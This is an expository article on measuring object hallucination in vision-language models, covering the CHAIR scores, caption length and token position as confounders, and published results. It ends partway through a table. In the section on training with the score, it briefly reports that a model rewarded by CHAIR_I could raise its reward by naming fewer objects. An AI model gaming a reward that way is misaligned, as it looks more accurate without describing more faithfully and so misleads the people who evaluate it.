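# Caption length and token position as confounders in studies of vision-language hallucination

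## How hallucinated objects are counted, and what a confounder is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Suppose we ask such a model to describe a photograph, and it writes, "A woman sits at a dining table with a laptop. A cat sleeps on the chair beside her. There is also a cup near her hand." The photograph contains the woman, table, laptop, cat and chair, but no cup.

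Researchers call the cup an object hallucination. The standard way of counting such errors comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, who pointed out that many visually impaired users of automatic captions prefer an incomplete description to a wrong one.

The cup in the invented caption comes in the last sentence because objects that are not in the image turn up mostly towards the end of long descriptions. It is harder to say why they do. As a caption goes on, the model typically gives less weight to the image and, at the same time, has more of its own text to work from. A researcher who compares hallucinated objects with correct ones will therefore find that they differ in both respects, and can easily mistake one of these differences for the cause when it merely varies with position.

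### How a model writes a caption

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe these models as having three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and the alignment network converts these into image tokens, which the language model can process alongside words. The prompt tokens come from the user's instruction, and the generated tokens are what the model writes after that.

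At step $t$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, write this as $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the image together with the instruction and $y_{<t}$ is everything generated so far. A decoding rule picks one token (greedy decoding takes the most probable), and the model adds it to the caption before the next step. Once the caption contains "laptop", that word is an input to every later step, whether or not the photograph shows a laptop.

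Attention is the mechanism by which a step draws on earlier tokens. The language model consists of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel; LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that recurs throughout this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads. Each head computes a score $s_j$ for every token available to it and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

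The head then mixes information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because of the division, the weights in each head sum to one, and the head's attention splits into three shares of a fixed total:

$$A_{\text{image}} + A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{generated}} = 1$$

If an attention head has 500 image tokens and 20 prompt tokens, and every token has the same score, the image holds 500/530 of the weight, or 94%, after 10 generated tokens. After 200 generated tokens, it holds 500/720, or 69%. The image's share falls only because more tokens divide the same total. Real heads spread their weight very unevenly, so these figures can't be used to predict how a particular model behaves, but one would expect some decline in image attention over a long caption even if nothing had gone wrong.

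Papers reduce all these weights to a single number, called image attention, in different ways. One of the detection scores that Chen and colleagues examine sums the weights on all image tokens over a range of layers and averages over the heads. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over the 20 image patches that receive the most attention. Levels of image attention are therefore not comparable between papers.

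### The CHAIR scores

Rohrbach and colleagues named their measure CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It uses MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs for which annotators outlined the objects and wrote captions, and covers only MSCOCO's 80 object categories. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

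The program then compares the result with a list of objects known to be in the image. The list combines the objects annotators outlined with those mentioned in human captions. Both sources are needed because each omits some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out much of the scene. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the hallucination rate came out too high.

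Two scores follow. In the notation now common:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

An object mention is a word in a caption that names something from the category list. The caption about the woman and her laptop has six: woman, dining table, laptop, cat, chair, cup. Rohrbach and colleagues give two more captions, both for a photograph of a woman on the phone. The first, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", has three mentions, but there is no bench in the photograph. The second ends with the phone and doesn't mention a bench.

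| Caption | Object mentions | Hallucinated | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, laptop, cat, cup | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Woman, phone, bench | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Woman, phone | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All three pooled | 11 | 2 | 0.18 |

For this set CHAIR_I is 2/11, or 0.18, and CHAIR_S is 2/3, or 0.67.

Papers describe CHAIR_I differently. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) presents it as a ratio within each caption. Averaging the three ratios in the table gives 0.17 instead of the pooled 0.18. This difference is trivial, but it can grow when caption lengths vary, because averaging gives a caption with two objects the same weight as a caption with twenty. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes CHAIR_I as the probability that a generated object is a hallucination, which fits only the pooled ratio.

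The "S" has moved further from its original meaning. It stood for "sentence", which was accurate enough in 2018, when captions averaged nine words and a caption was a sentence. Li and colleagues replaced "sentences" with "captions" in the formula. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) still uses "sentences", for outputs of up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) keeps the label "sentence-level" but defines the score over captions, also with a limit of 512 tokens. In current work the unit is nearly always the whole description, however many sentences it has. This makes a large difference for the caption with the cup, which has one faulty sentence out of three but counts as one faulty caption out of one.

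This makes old and new scores hard to compare. The captioning systems of 2018 had CHAIR_S values between 7.4% and 17.7% on the standard test images. Zohrabi and colleagues measured 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, and 24.8% and 31.6% for two models from 2025, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The LLaVA captions averaged 91 tokens, which gave each one far more room for at least one error than a nine-word sentence has, so the higher score does not by itself show that captioning got worse.

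### Labelling faults

CHAIR works by matching strings. Li and colleagues objected that its hand-made rules had never been adapted to the way vision-language models write and could misclassify objects. A hallucinated lamp costs a model nothing, because lamps are not on the list of 80. Chen and colleagues describe several other faults:

- "Orange" counts as the fruit even where it describes a colour. This happened mostly with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, and Chen and colleagues dropped the word from their main analyses. Their conclusions were the same with it put back.
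- A caption of an empty park may remark that people would enjoy a sunny afternoon there. CHAIR scores "people" as a hallucination, though the caption never claims that anyone is present.
- If a caption quotes the writing on a shirt and the writing includes the word "cat", that counts as a cat.
- If the image shows one person and the caption describes two, the second person passes as correct, because the category "person" is in the image.

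The park example is the most worrying of these for a study of position, because long descriptions often close with remarks about the mood of a scene or what one might do there. If false labels collect in those remarks, they will inflate the number of late hallucinations even if the model makes no more mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that their main results hold up under labelling that takes context into account, which is reassuring for their study but is little evidence about studies that made no such check.

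Repeated mentions are a separate problem. Adding "The table is wooden" to the caption about the woman and her laptop raises the number of mentions from six to seven, so CHAIR_I falls from 1/6 to 1/7 even though the caption still mentions the cup. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the first mention of each object, whereas Zohrabi and colleagues keep every mention and record whether it is the first. Results can differ between first mentions and all mentions, so it is worth checking which a paper used.

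Matching each word to a token is another, less obvious source of error. When a word spans several tokens, both groups use the first. Chen and colleagues found that a simple search for "table" can match an earlier "tablecloth", which would give the table the wrong position. They added checks to prevent this but concede that some false matches must remain.

### Length, position and relative position

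Papers on this subject use "late" and "long" loosely, so it is important to distinguish three quantities. Caption length is the number of tokens or words in a whole caption. Token position is a token's index counted from the start of the generated caption, so it can differ between mentions in the same caption. Relative position, which some papers call PoScore, is token position divided by caption length.

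Counting words instead of tokens, the caption about the woman and her laptop has a length of 26, and "cup" is word 23, so its relative position is 23/26, or 0.88. In a caption of 200 words, word 23 has a relative position of only 0.12, and a mention at 0.88 would be at about word 177. The two mentions at 0.88 have the same relative position, but one follows 22 words and the other follows about 176. If accumulated text or falling attention drives hallucination, there is no reason to expect the same risk for both.

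Relative position also depends on text that does not exist yet. When the model writes word 23, it may stop three words later or go on for another page, and under step-by-step generation the eventual length cannot affect the choice of "cup". Relative position is therefore a poor candidate for a cause, but it can still be a good predictor after the fact, and Chen and colleagues test it as one alongside plain token position.

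### The two hypotheses

According to the attention-decay hypothesis, late hallucinations occur because attention to the image falls as the caption grows. If this is right, a model whose attention to the image stayed constant throughout the caption should make fewer late errors, even when the preceding text is the same.

According to the context hypothesis, late hallucinations occur because the model relies increasingly on the text it has already written. If so, mentioning the woman, the table and the laptop in earlier sentences makes the model more likely to hallucinate a cup, and changing those sentences should change that risk even if attention to the image stays the same.

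The two hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. Attention weights sum to one, so in any head where the prompt's share is steady, any weight the image loses goes to the generated text. A graph of falling attention to the image and a graph of rising attention to the caption may therefore show the same change, and neither could be used to distinguish between the hypotheses.

### Confounders and mediators

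A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and the outcome, and so can create an association between them or hide one. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. The same variable can be either, depending on the question.

For hallucination, the suspected causal diagram has position at its head and arrows running out from it:

- position → image attention → risk of hallucination
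- position → amount of earlier text → risk of hallucination
- position → difficulty of the object named → risk of hallucination

The third arrow rests on a suggestion by Chen and colleagues that models may name large, prominent objects before small ones, which are harder to recognise. There may also be a direct arrow from position to risk, covering any effect of position that the other three leave out.

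Now ask what image attention does. Position is a confounder for this question, because it affects attention and it also affects the risk of error by routes that have nothing to do with attention. Zohrabi and colleagues identify it as one, along with whether a mention is the first of its object. Some invented numbers show the damage. Let attention depend on position alone, so that it makes no difference at all to whether an object is real:

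| | Object mentions | Hallucinated | Image attention of each mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 100 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Late in the caption | 100 | 30 | 0.10 |

Averaged over all mentions, image attention is 0.22 for correct mentions and 0.13 for hallucinated ones. This whole difference arises because 30 of the 35 hallucinations are late. Among early mentions the two groups have identical attention, and the same is true among late mentions, so the overall gap is not good evidence that hallucinations come from neglect of the image. The simplest way to adjust for position is to compare correct and hallucinated mentions at the same token position. In real captions, Zohrabi and colleagues found that this reversed the gap at most positions.

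If the question is instead how much a late position in the caption raises a mention's risk by any route, image attention is a mediator, and adjusting for it is a mistake. Suppose the risk is 5% wherever attention is strong and 30% wherever it is weak, and that attention is strong for 90 of 100 early mentions but only 20 of 100 late ones. The risk is then 7.5% early and 25% late, and position causes the whole difference of 17.5 percentage points through its effect on attention. But an analyst who compares only mentions with strong attention finds a risk of 5% in both positions, and might well report that position has no effect. That comparison estimates only the part of the effect that bypasses attention. Even that estimate is safe only if nothing else affects both attention and risk, and the difficulty of the object could easily affect both.

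Difficulty also complicates the total effect of position. If we start with a late slot in the caption and ask what is left to mention there, position determines difficulty, as in the diagram. If we instead start with a particular small object and ask when the model will mention it, difficulty determines position and is therefore a confounder that the analyst should adjust for. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they lead to different analyses, so a study should state which one it uses.

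Caption length raises the same issue when researchers test a remedy for hallucination. If the remedy shortens captions and shorter captions contain fewer errors, length is a mediator, and the raw fall in CHAIR_S is the remedy's total effect. Researchers can hold length constant to test the narrower question of whether the remedy reduces errors other than by shortening captions, which is what most people who want a more accurate model care about.

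Position matching cannot separate the effect of token position from the effect of the amount of earlier text, and more observational data would not help, because the amount of earlier text in tokens is always the position minus one. The content of the earlier text can still vary between mentions at the same position, but researchers have to change that content to find out whether it matters.

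## How caption length changes hallucination rates by arithmetic alone

Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of naming an absent object at every object mention, independent of its other mentions. Its CHAIR_S will rise with caption length, even though neither falling attention nor accumulated text makes the model worse as it writes.

A caption with $m$ mentions is free of hallucinations only if all $m$ are correct, which happens with probability $(1-p)^m$. The expected share of faulty captions is therefore

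$$\text{CHAIR}_S = 1-(1-p)^m$$

For CHAIR_I, we expect $mp$ hallucinated mentions out of $m$, and dividing by $m$ gives $p$ whatever the length. With $p$ at 5%:

| Mentions per caption | Expected CHAIR_I | Expected CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 8 | 5% | 34% |
| 15 | 5% | 54% |

Anyone who saw only the last column might think that the bottom row came from a much less reliable model.

We also can't work back from a published CHAIR_S to an error rate without knowing the number of mentions per caption. Zohrabi and colleagues' figure of 24.8% for Qwen3-VL would follow from an error rate of 4.0% if captions had 7 mentions each, but from only 1.9% if they had 15.

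### When later mentions are riskier

CHAIR_I is unaffected by length only as long as the error rate is constant. If the $k$-th mention has its own rate $p_k$, a caption with $n$ mentions has these expected scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Each object mention that is more likely to be hallucinated than the average of those before it raises CHAIR_I. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5's captions, 4.12% of object mentions were hallucinated in the first claim (roughly, the first sentence), 6.81% in the second, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards. The next table applies these rates to a constructed example in which every claim contains exactly one object mention and the mentions are independent.

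| Caption stops after | Rate in the last claim | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim | 4.12% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 claims | 6.81% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| 3 claims | 9.74% | 6.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 claims | 17.92% | 9.6% | 33.8% |

Stopping after two claims instead of four lowers CHAIR_I by 43% and CHAIR_S by more than two-thirds, even though the model is no more accurate at any position.

The example exaggerates the effect on the real captions. Their overall CHAIR_I was 7.07%, well below 9.6%, so the early claims must have contained more than an equal share of the mentions. Keeping only the first two claims would reduce the score to between 4.12% and 6.81%, a relative cut of 4% to 42%. The fourth rate is also subject to selection, because only captions with a fourth claim contribute to it, and these may describe more crowded scenes.

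### What independence leaves out

The calculation for CHAIR_I doesn't require errors to be independent, because expected counts add up either way. CHAIR_S depends much more on how the errors are spread across captions. If each caption has 15 mentions and 5% of all mentions are hallucinated, CHAIR_S would be 5% if the errors all fell in a few captions that were entirely wrong, and 75% if no caption had more than one error. Independence gives 54%, but the rate for real captions may be far from that.

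*Say Less, Hallucinate Less* (Lee, 2026) reports 3,711 object mentions in 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, of which 534 were hallucinated. With 7.4 mentions per caption and an error rate of 14.4%, the formula predicts a CHAIR_S of 68%, but the measured value was 47.2%. Variation in mentions per caption lowers the prediction only a little (to about 65%, if the standard deviation is three mentions), so errors evidently cluster in some captions.

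Repetition explains part of the clustering. These captions named only 3.2 distinct object categories on average, so more than half of the mentions were repeats, and a model that has invented a cup may well mention it again. But if we count each category once per caption, 26.4% of the named categories were absent from the image, and the formula predicts 63%, which is still too high. Some images are presumably harder than others, and one invented object may also make the next more likely, as the context hypothesis predicts. Both would produce clusters, and we can't tell them apart from a count of errors per caption.

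Repeating real objects also lowers CHAIR_I, as the extra sentence about the wooden table did. Lee's totals imply that the model mentioned a real object about 2.7 times in a caption but a hallucinated one about 1.3 times, which is why the error rate is 14.4% by mention and 26.4% by category. A longer caption can therefore raise or lower this score, depending on what the additional text is about.

### Averaging, and the reward for saying less

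If the error rate is constant, the pooled and per-caption versions of CHAIR_I agree in expectation. They differ when the rate rises over the course of a caption and captions vary in length. Suppose half the captions in the constructed example stop after two claims and half after four. The average of the per-caption ratios is (5.5 + 9.6)/2, or about 7.6%. The pooled score is 8.3%, because the longer captions contain two-thirds of the claims. Averaging gives a lower score here but doesn't remove the effect of length, since both versions would fall to 5.5% if every caption stopped after two claims.

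Neither version penalises omissions. For a photograph of eight objects, a caption that names only two of them has a CHAIR_I of zero, while a caption that names seven of them and one absent object has a CHAIR_I of 12.5%. CHAIR_S counts even a caption that names nothing on the list of 80 categories as free of hallucination. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a method can lower CHAIR_S by describing less.

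This becomes a practical problem when someone trains a model on the score. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, considered using one minus the per-caption CHAIR_I as a reward and rejected it, since a model could earn a high reward by naming fewer objects. They combined precision (the share of named objects that are present) with recall (the share of present objects that the caption names), using the harmonic mean of the two:

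$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The short caption in the example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its $F_1$ is 0.40. The longer caption has a higher $F_1$ of 0.88.

A caption that stops early may be an improvement for users who prefer an incomplete description to a wrong one, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better at recognising objects.

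### What happened when researchers changed the prompt

Li and colleagues noticed the problem in 2023, in the first generation of these models. They gave five models two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image", and reported the average caption length alongside the scores. In the table, the first prompt's figure comes before the arrow.

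| Model | Average length | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

The four models that wrote more under the second prompt also scored worse on both measures. MiniGPT-4 comes closest to a constant error rate. Its captions became almost five times as long and its CHAIR_S more than tripled, but its CHAIR_I rose by only about a third. mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR_I doubled, which a constant error rate can't produce. The prompt also changed the ranking, since LLaVA had a lower CHAIR_I than MultiModal-GPT under the first prompt and a higher one under the second.

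InstructBLIP, the apparent exception, had very low scores under both prompts, but it also wrote only about eight words each time. When Nguyen and colleagues later asked it for "a detailed description of the image", its CHAIR_S was 60.9%, against 3.1% for a short caption, and its CHAIR_I was 27.0%, against 2.4%. Its low scores in the earlier test seem to have had a lot to do with the shortness of its captions.

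These comparisons still don't isolate length. A prompt can change which objects a model names and how much it speculates from the first word onwards, so the longer caption is usually a different text rather than an extension of the short one. Scores also vary between studies that use the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of 60.6% for mPLUG-Owl with the same "short caption" prompt for which Li and colleagues had reported 25.4%. The difference could come from longer captions, a different version of the model or different decoding settings.

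### What happened when they changed the stopping point

Limiting the number of tokens comes closer to isolating the arithmetic effect of length than changing the prompt does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked mPLUG-Owl to describe images under four token limits. Instead of using CHAIR, they had a fine-tuned language model compare each response with human captions of the image and judge whether it contained a hallucination. The share of responses with a hallucination, a measure similar to CHAIR_S, was 33.1% with a limit of 128 tokens, 35.7% with 256, 35.9% with 512 and 37.0% with 1,024.

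One would expect the curve to flatten, since a limit affects only responses that would otherwise exceed it. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the judge agreed with human annotators on just 61% of responses across the three models tested. For mPLUG-Owl, it flagged 43% of the responses in which annotators had found a hallucination, but also 35% or 40% (the paper's tables disagree) of those in which they had found none. A judge with this error pattern would report a rise of only 3 to 8 points even if the true rate went from zero to 100%. The increase of 3.9 points is in the expected direction, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how strongly length affected the true rate. Sampling had a much larger effect on the hallucination rate reported by the same judge, which was 24.7% when mPLUG-Owl used greedy decoding and 42.4% when it drew from the five most probable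 tokens.

Greedy decoding gives a cleaner test because lowering the token limit cuts the text off without changing the words before the cut. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, scored a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with greedy decoding at limits of 512 and 64 tokens.

Lee achieved the same thing without a fixed limit. A caption ends when the model picks a special end token, and he added a constant $b$ to that token's score at every step. Let $\ell_t(\text{end})$ be the log-probability of the end token at step $t$, and $m_t$ that of the most probable other token. With greedy decoding, the caption stops at the first step where

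$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \geq m_t$$

The constant doesn't change any choice before that step, so it only cuts the original caption short. Unlike a token limit, it tends to end the caption where the model was already close to stopping. The table shows both studies, with Lee's captions ordered from those of the unmodified model to those stopped progressively earlier.

| Captions | Average length | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) | Recall (%) |
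|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, limit 512 | 97.2 | 12.9 | 46.2 | 80.3 |
| Xing and colleagues, limit 64 | 54.9 | 6.2 | 21.0 | 66.3 |
| Lee, unmodified | 89.7 | 14.4 | 47.2 | 80.5 |
| Lee, stopped early | 66.5 | 10.6 | 34.6 | 76.4 |
| Lee, stopped earlier | 51.8 | 7.7 | 22.4 | 67.9 |
| Lee, stopped earliest | 47.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 65.0 |

In both studies, removing a little under half of the text roughly halved both scores, without retraining the model or changing how it processed the image. Recall fell by 13 or 14 points because the discarded text also named real objects.

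We can use Lee's figures to estimate how much of the fall in CHAIR_S comes from having fewer mentions alone. At an average of 51.8 words, captions had 4.6 mentions instead of 7.4, and the error rate was 7.7% instead of 14.4%. Under the independence formula, CHAIR_S falls from 68% to 31%. These levels are too high, as before, but the proportional fall is about right. Changing only the number of mentions lowers CHAIR_S from 68% to 51%, a little under half of the total fall. If we change the error rate first, the number of mentions accounts for a bit more than a third. The rest comes from the discarded mentions having an unusually high error rate, with roughly a quarter of them hallucinated.

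Differences of this size could easily distort a comparison between papers. Han and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 21.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, less than half of what Lee measured for the same model. Their captions averaged only 3.3 claims, and their score is close to what Xing and colleagues got with a 64-token limit, so shorter captions are the most likely explanation for the lower score.

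All of these measurements, including those published in 2026, are on models from 2023. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) plots hallucination against response length for a somewhat newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, and again finds that the model generally hallucinates more in longer outputs. After additional training, the model had a lower rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%, so the slope is not the same for every model. There still seems to be no comparable curve for Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5. Like any model's, their CHAIR_S will tend to grow as they name more objects, but their CHAIR_I will tend to grow only if later mentions are still more likely to be hallucinated than earlier ones.

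## Where in a caption hallucinated objects appear

Studies since 2023 have consistently found that objects mentioned later in a caption are more likely to be hallucinated than those mentioned earlier, in both older and newer models. But among other changes along a caption, the objects also get smaller, and the captions that reach a late position may describe more crowded images. Plotting errors by position therefore does not identify their cause.

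### Relative position in the first studies

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, used human labels to identify hallucinated objects in MiniGPT-4's descriptions of 200 MSCOCO images. They plotted each object's relative position, which they named PoScore, and found that hallucinated objects clustered towards the end of the descriptions. They found the same pattern in a larger set of 5,000 MSCOCO examples, in hand-labelled descriptions of images from ImageNet and Conceptual Captions, and in short captions by models such as OFA and BLIP-2.

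A plot like this shows where hallucinated objects appear, but not how likely a late object is to be hallucinated, because correct objects may also cluster near the end. For six models, Zhou and colleagues also report the share of late objects that were hallucinated, counting an object as late if it appears beyond a chosen relative position. The table lists these shares alongside each model's overall CHAIR_I.

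| Model | Late objects hallucinated (%) | Overall CHAIR_I (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA | 33.1 | 11.3 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 44.2 | 13.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.9 | 16.5 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 41.8 | 11.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.9 | 8.2 |

In five of the six models, the late share was roughly three to five times the overall rate. The two columns come from different sets of images, so these ratios are approximate.

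Zhou and colleagues treat position as one of three causes of hallucination, along with co-occurrence (the model has learned that certain objects appear together) and uncertainty about which word comes next. They support the other two with theorems about a simplified model, but for position they only cite earlier work on how errors accumulate in time series. They suggest that early mistakes lead to more mistakes later. This doesn't fit the short captions very well, because they leave little room for mistakes to accumulate, yet their hallucinated objects also clustered at the end.

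A much larger set of human labels shows the same tendency. M-HalDetect contains 16,000 InstructBLIP captions, with text labeled as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* plots these labels by token position, and the inaccurate text falls mostly in the later part of the response. Closing remarks about the mood of a scene can inflate CHAIR's count of late errors, but here they should mostly be labeled "analysis", which covers interpretation that goes beyond the visible evidence. However, "inaccurate" is broader than object hallucination, since it also covers wrong statements about real objects.

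### Counting sentence by sentence

Han and colleagues, whose rates per mention appeared in the previous section, provide the most detailed recent count. They took 1,500 captions that LLaVA-1.5 had generated with greedy decoding for three samples of 500 MSCOCO images, and split them at sentence-ending punctuation into 4,989 claims. They labeled hallucinated objects with CHAIR. They also report the share of claims with at least one hallucinated object, counting only claims that name an object.

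| Position of the claim | Mentions hallucinated (%) | Claims with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12 | 6.67 |
| Second | 6.81 | 10.47 |
| Third | 9.74 | 13.60 |
| Fourth or later | 17.92 | 19.90 |

The rate per mention rises more than fourfold from the first row to the last, while the rate per claim only triples. The most likely reason is that early sentences name more objects than late ones, so each has more chances to name an object that isn't there. Errors that cluster in the same late sentence would have a similar effect. A study that counts by claim will therefore tend to report a flatter curve than one that counts by mention, even for the same captions.

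Repeated mentions probably make the rise in both columns look smaller. An object can be repeated only after the caption has named it, so repeats become possible as the text goes on. Lee's totals for the same model imply that about 26% of first mentions were hallucinated but only about 5% of repeats. If late sentences contain more repeats, the hallucination risk for newly named objects rises more steeply than the table shows.

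### Newer models

Chen and colleagues, who count only first mentions, give figures for six open models, each of which described 5,000 MSCOCO images. To see what the figures mean, suppose we draw one hallucinated object and one correct object at random from all of a model's captions. If position made no difference, the hallucinated object would come later half the time. The table shows how often it actually did. (This probability is the same quantity as the AUROC, a standard score for detectors.)

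| Model | Objects hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated object later, by token position (%) | Hallucinated object later, by relative position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1 | 72.2 | 72.7 |

The first three models date from 2023 and the others are newer. In the newer models, hallucinated and correct objects overlap more in position, but the hallucinated object still comes later in roughly three pairs out of four. Chen and colleagues report that their findings on position also hold for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

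Relative position separates the two groups slightly better than token position in all six models. This counts slightly against any explanation based purely on the amount of earlier text, since I would then expect token position to do better. The largest difference is only 1.4 points, though, so I wouldn't conclude much from it.

Most of the pairs combine objects from different captions, so these percentages also reflect any differences between images with long captions and images with short ones.

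### What else changes along a caption

Models tend to describe large objects before small ones. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had several models caption 500 images from Visual Genome, a dataset with dense object annotations. They matched the object words in the captions to the annotated objects and used the bounding boxes to calculate how much of the image each object filled. The average object size fell consistently from the start of the caption to the end.

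Small objects are probably less noticeable and harder to recognise, although Feng and colleagues measured only size. Their curve also covers only real objects, because a hallucinated object has no bounding box. It shows that hallucinations become more common in the part of the caption where models describe small things, but not that the model mistook a small thing for something else.

Objects mentioned late in a caption may also be guesses more often. Zhou and colleagues found that hallucinated objects were mostly words the model was uncertain about. In one description of people around a table, MiniGPT-4 invented a window. It gave "window" a probability of 0.15, close to "book" at 0.17 and "child" at 0.13. But Zhou and colleagues analysed uncertainty and position separately, so their results don't show whether such near-ties become more frequent later in a caption.

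Small objects also make the labels less reliable, because annotators often leave them out. Feng and colleagues checked the hallucinations that CHAIR flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 MSCOCO images and judged more than 55% of the flags unjustified. Some false flags came from misread phrases, such as a mention of seats for passengers or a statement that there were no cars. Others came from real objects missing from the human captions, including a laptop's keyboard and a traffic light. They argue that both problems get worse as captions become more detailed, but they don't break the results down by position.

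False flags on this scale could, in principle, produce the whole of Han and colleagues' curve. Their overall CHAIR_I was 7.07%, so if 55% of the flags were false, the true rate would be about 3.2%. That rate could even be the same in every sentence if 23% of the flags were false in first claims and 82% in the fourth and later ones. This is an extreme case, and it can't be the general explanation, because errors were also concentrated late in the human-labelled captions from MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Still, it is hard to know how steep a CHAIR curve really is without checking a sample of early and late labels by hand.

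### Which captions reach a late position

Only long captions have late sentences. If cluttered images produce longer captions and are also harder to describe, the error rate across captions will rise with position even if it is constant within each caption.

In a hypothetical example, 100 captions of simple images contain four object mentions each, and 100 captions of cluttered images contain eight each. Every mention has a 5% risk of being hallucinated in the first group and a 20% risk in the second, regardless of position. For simplicity, the table gives position in mentions instead of tokens.

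| | Mentions 1–4 | Mentions 5–8 | First half of caption | Second half of caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 5% | – | 5% | 5% |
| Long captions | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All captions | 12.5% | 20% | 15% | 15% |

The combined hallucination rate rises from 12.5% to 20% when position is counted from the start of the caption, even though the rate doesn't rise within any single caption. The combined rate is flat when position is measured relative to caption length, because every caption then contributes both early and late mentions.

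The flat line hides the difference between short and long captions, so it isn't a good reason to prefer relative position. Splitting it by length would reveal a gap of 5% against 20% in the second half, but an analyst could easily attribute this to the extra text before a late mention in a long caption. The first column rules out that explanation, because mentions 1–4 have the same number of mentions before them in short and long captions. The gap there must come from something else, such as the images.

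If risk depended only on the order of mentions, at 5% for the first four and 20% for the next four, short and long captions would have the same rate in the first column, and the relative curve would rise from 5% to 15%. Comparing long and short captions over the positions they share is therefore a useful check.

Han and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their counts allow a rough test of whether selection could explain everything. Suppose each caption had a constant error rate. Captions with a second claim averaged 6.81%, compared with 4.12% for all captions. Even if captions without a second claim contained no errors, those with one could make up at most 4.12/6.81, or about 60%, of the total. By the same reasoning, at most 42% could have a third claim and at most 23% a fourth. For the total to reach 4,989 claims, captions with a fourth claim would have to average more than eight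 sentences, while about 40% of all captions stopped after one.

This would be a strange mixture of lengths, so the error rate probably does rise within captions. But the test assumes that sentences contain similar numbers of object mentions, which may well be wrong. A late sentence about a simple scene may name no objects, and then late mentions would come from cluttered images even more often than late sentences do.

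### Explanations that fit the same curve

Even a real rise in the hallucination rate within captions has several possible explanations, and labeling errors can make the rate appear to rise when it doesn't. For each possibility, the table gives a prediction that can't be tested with a position curve.

| Explanation | Why the measured rate rises | Prediction that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
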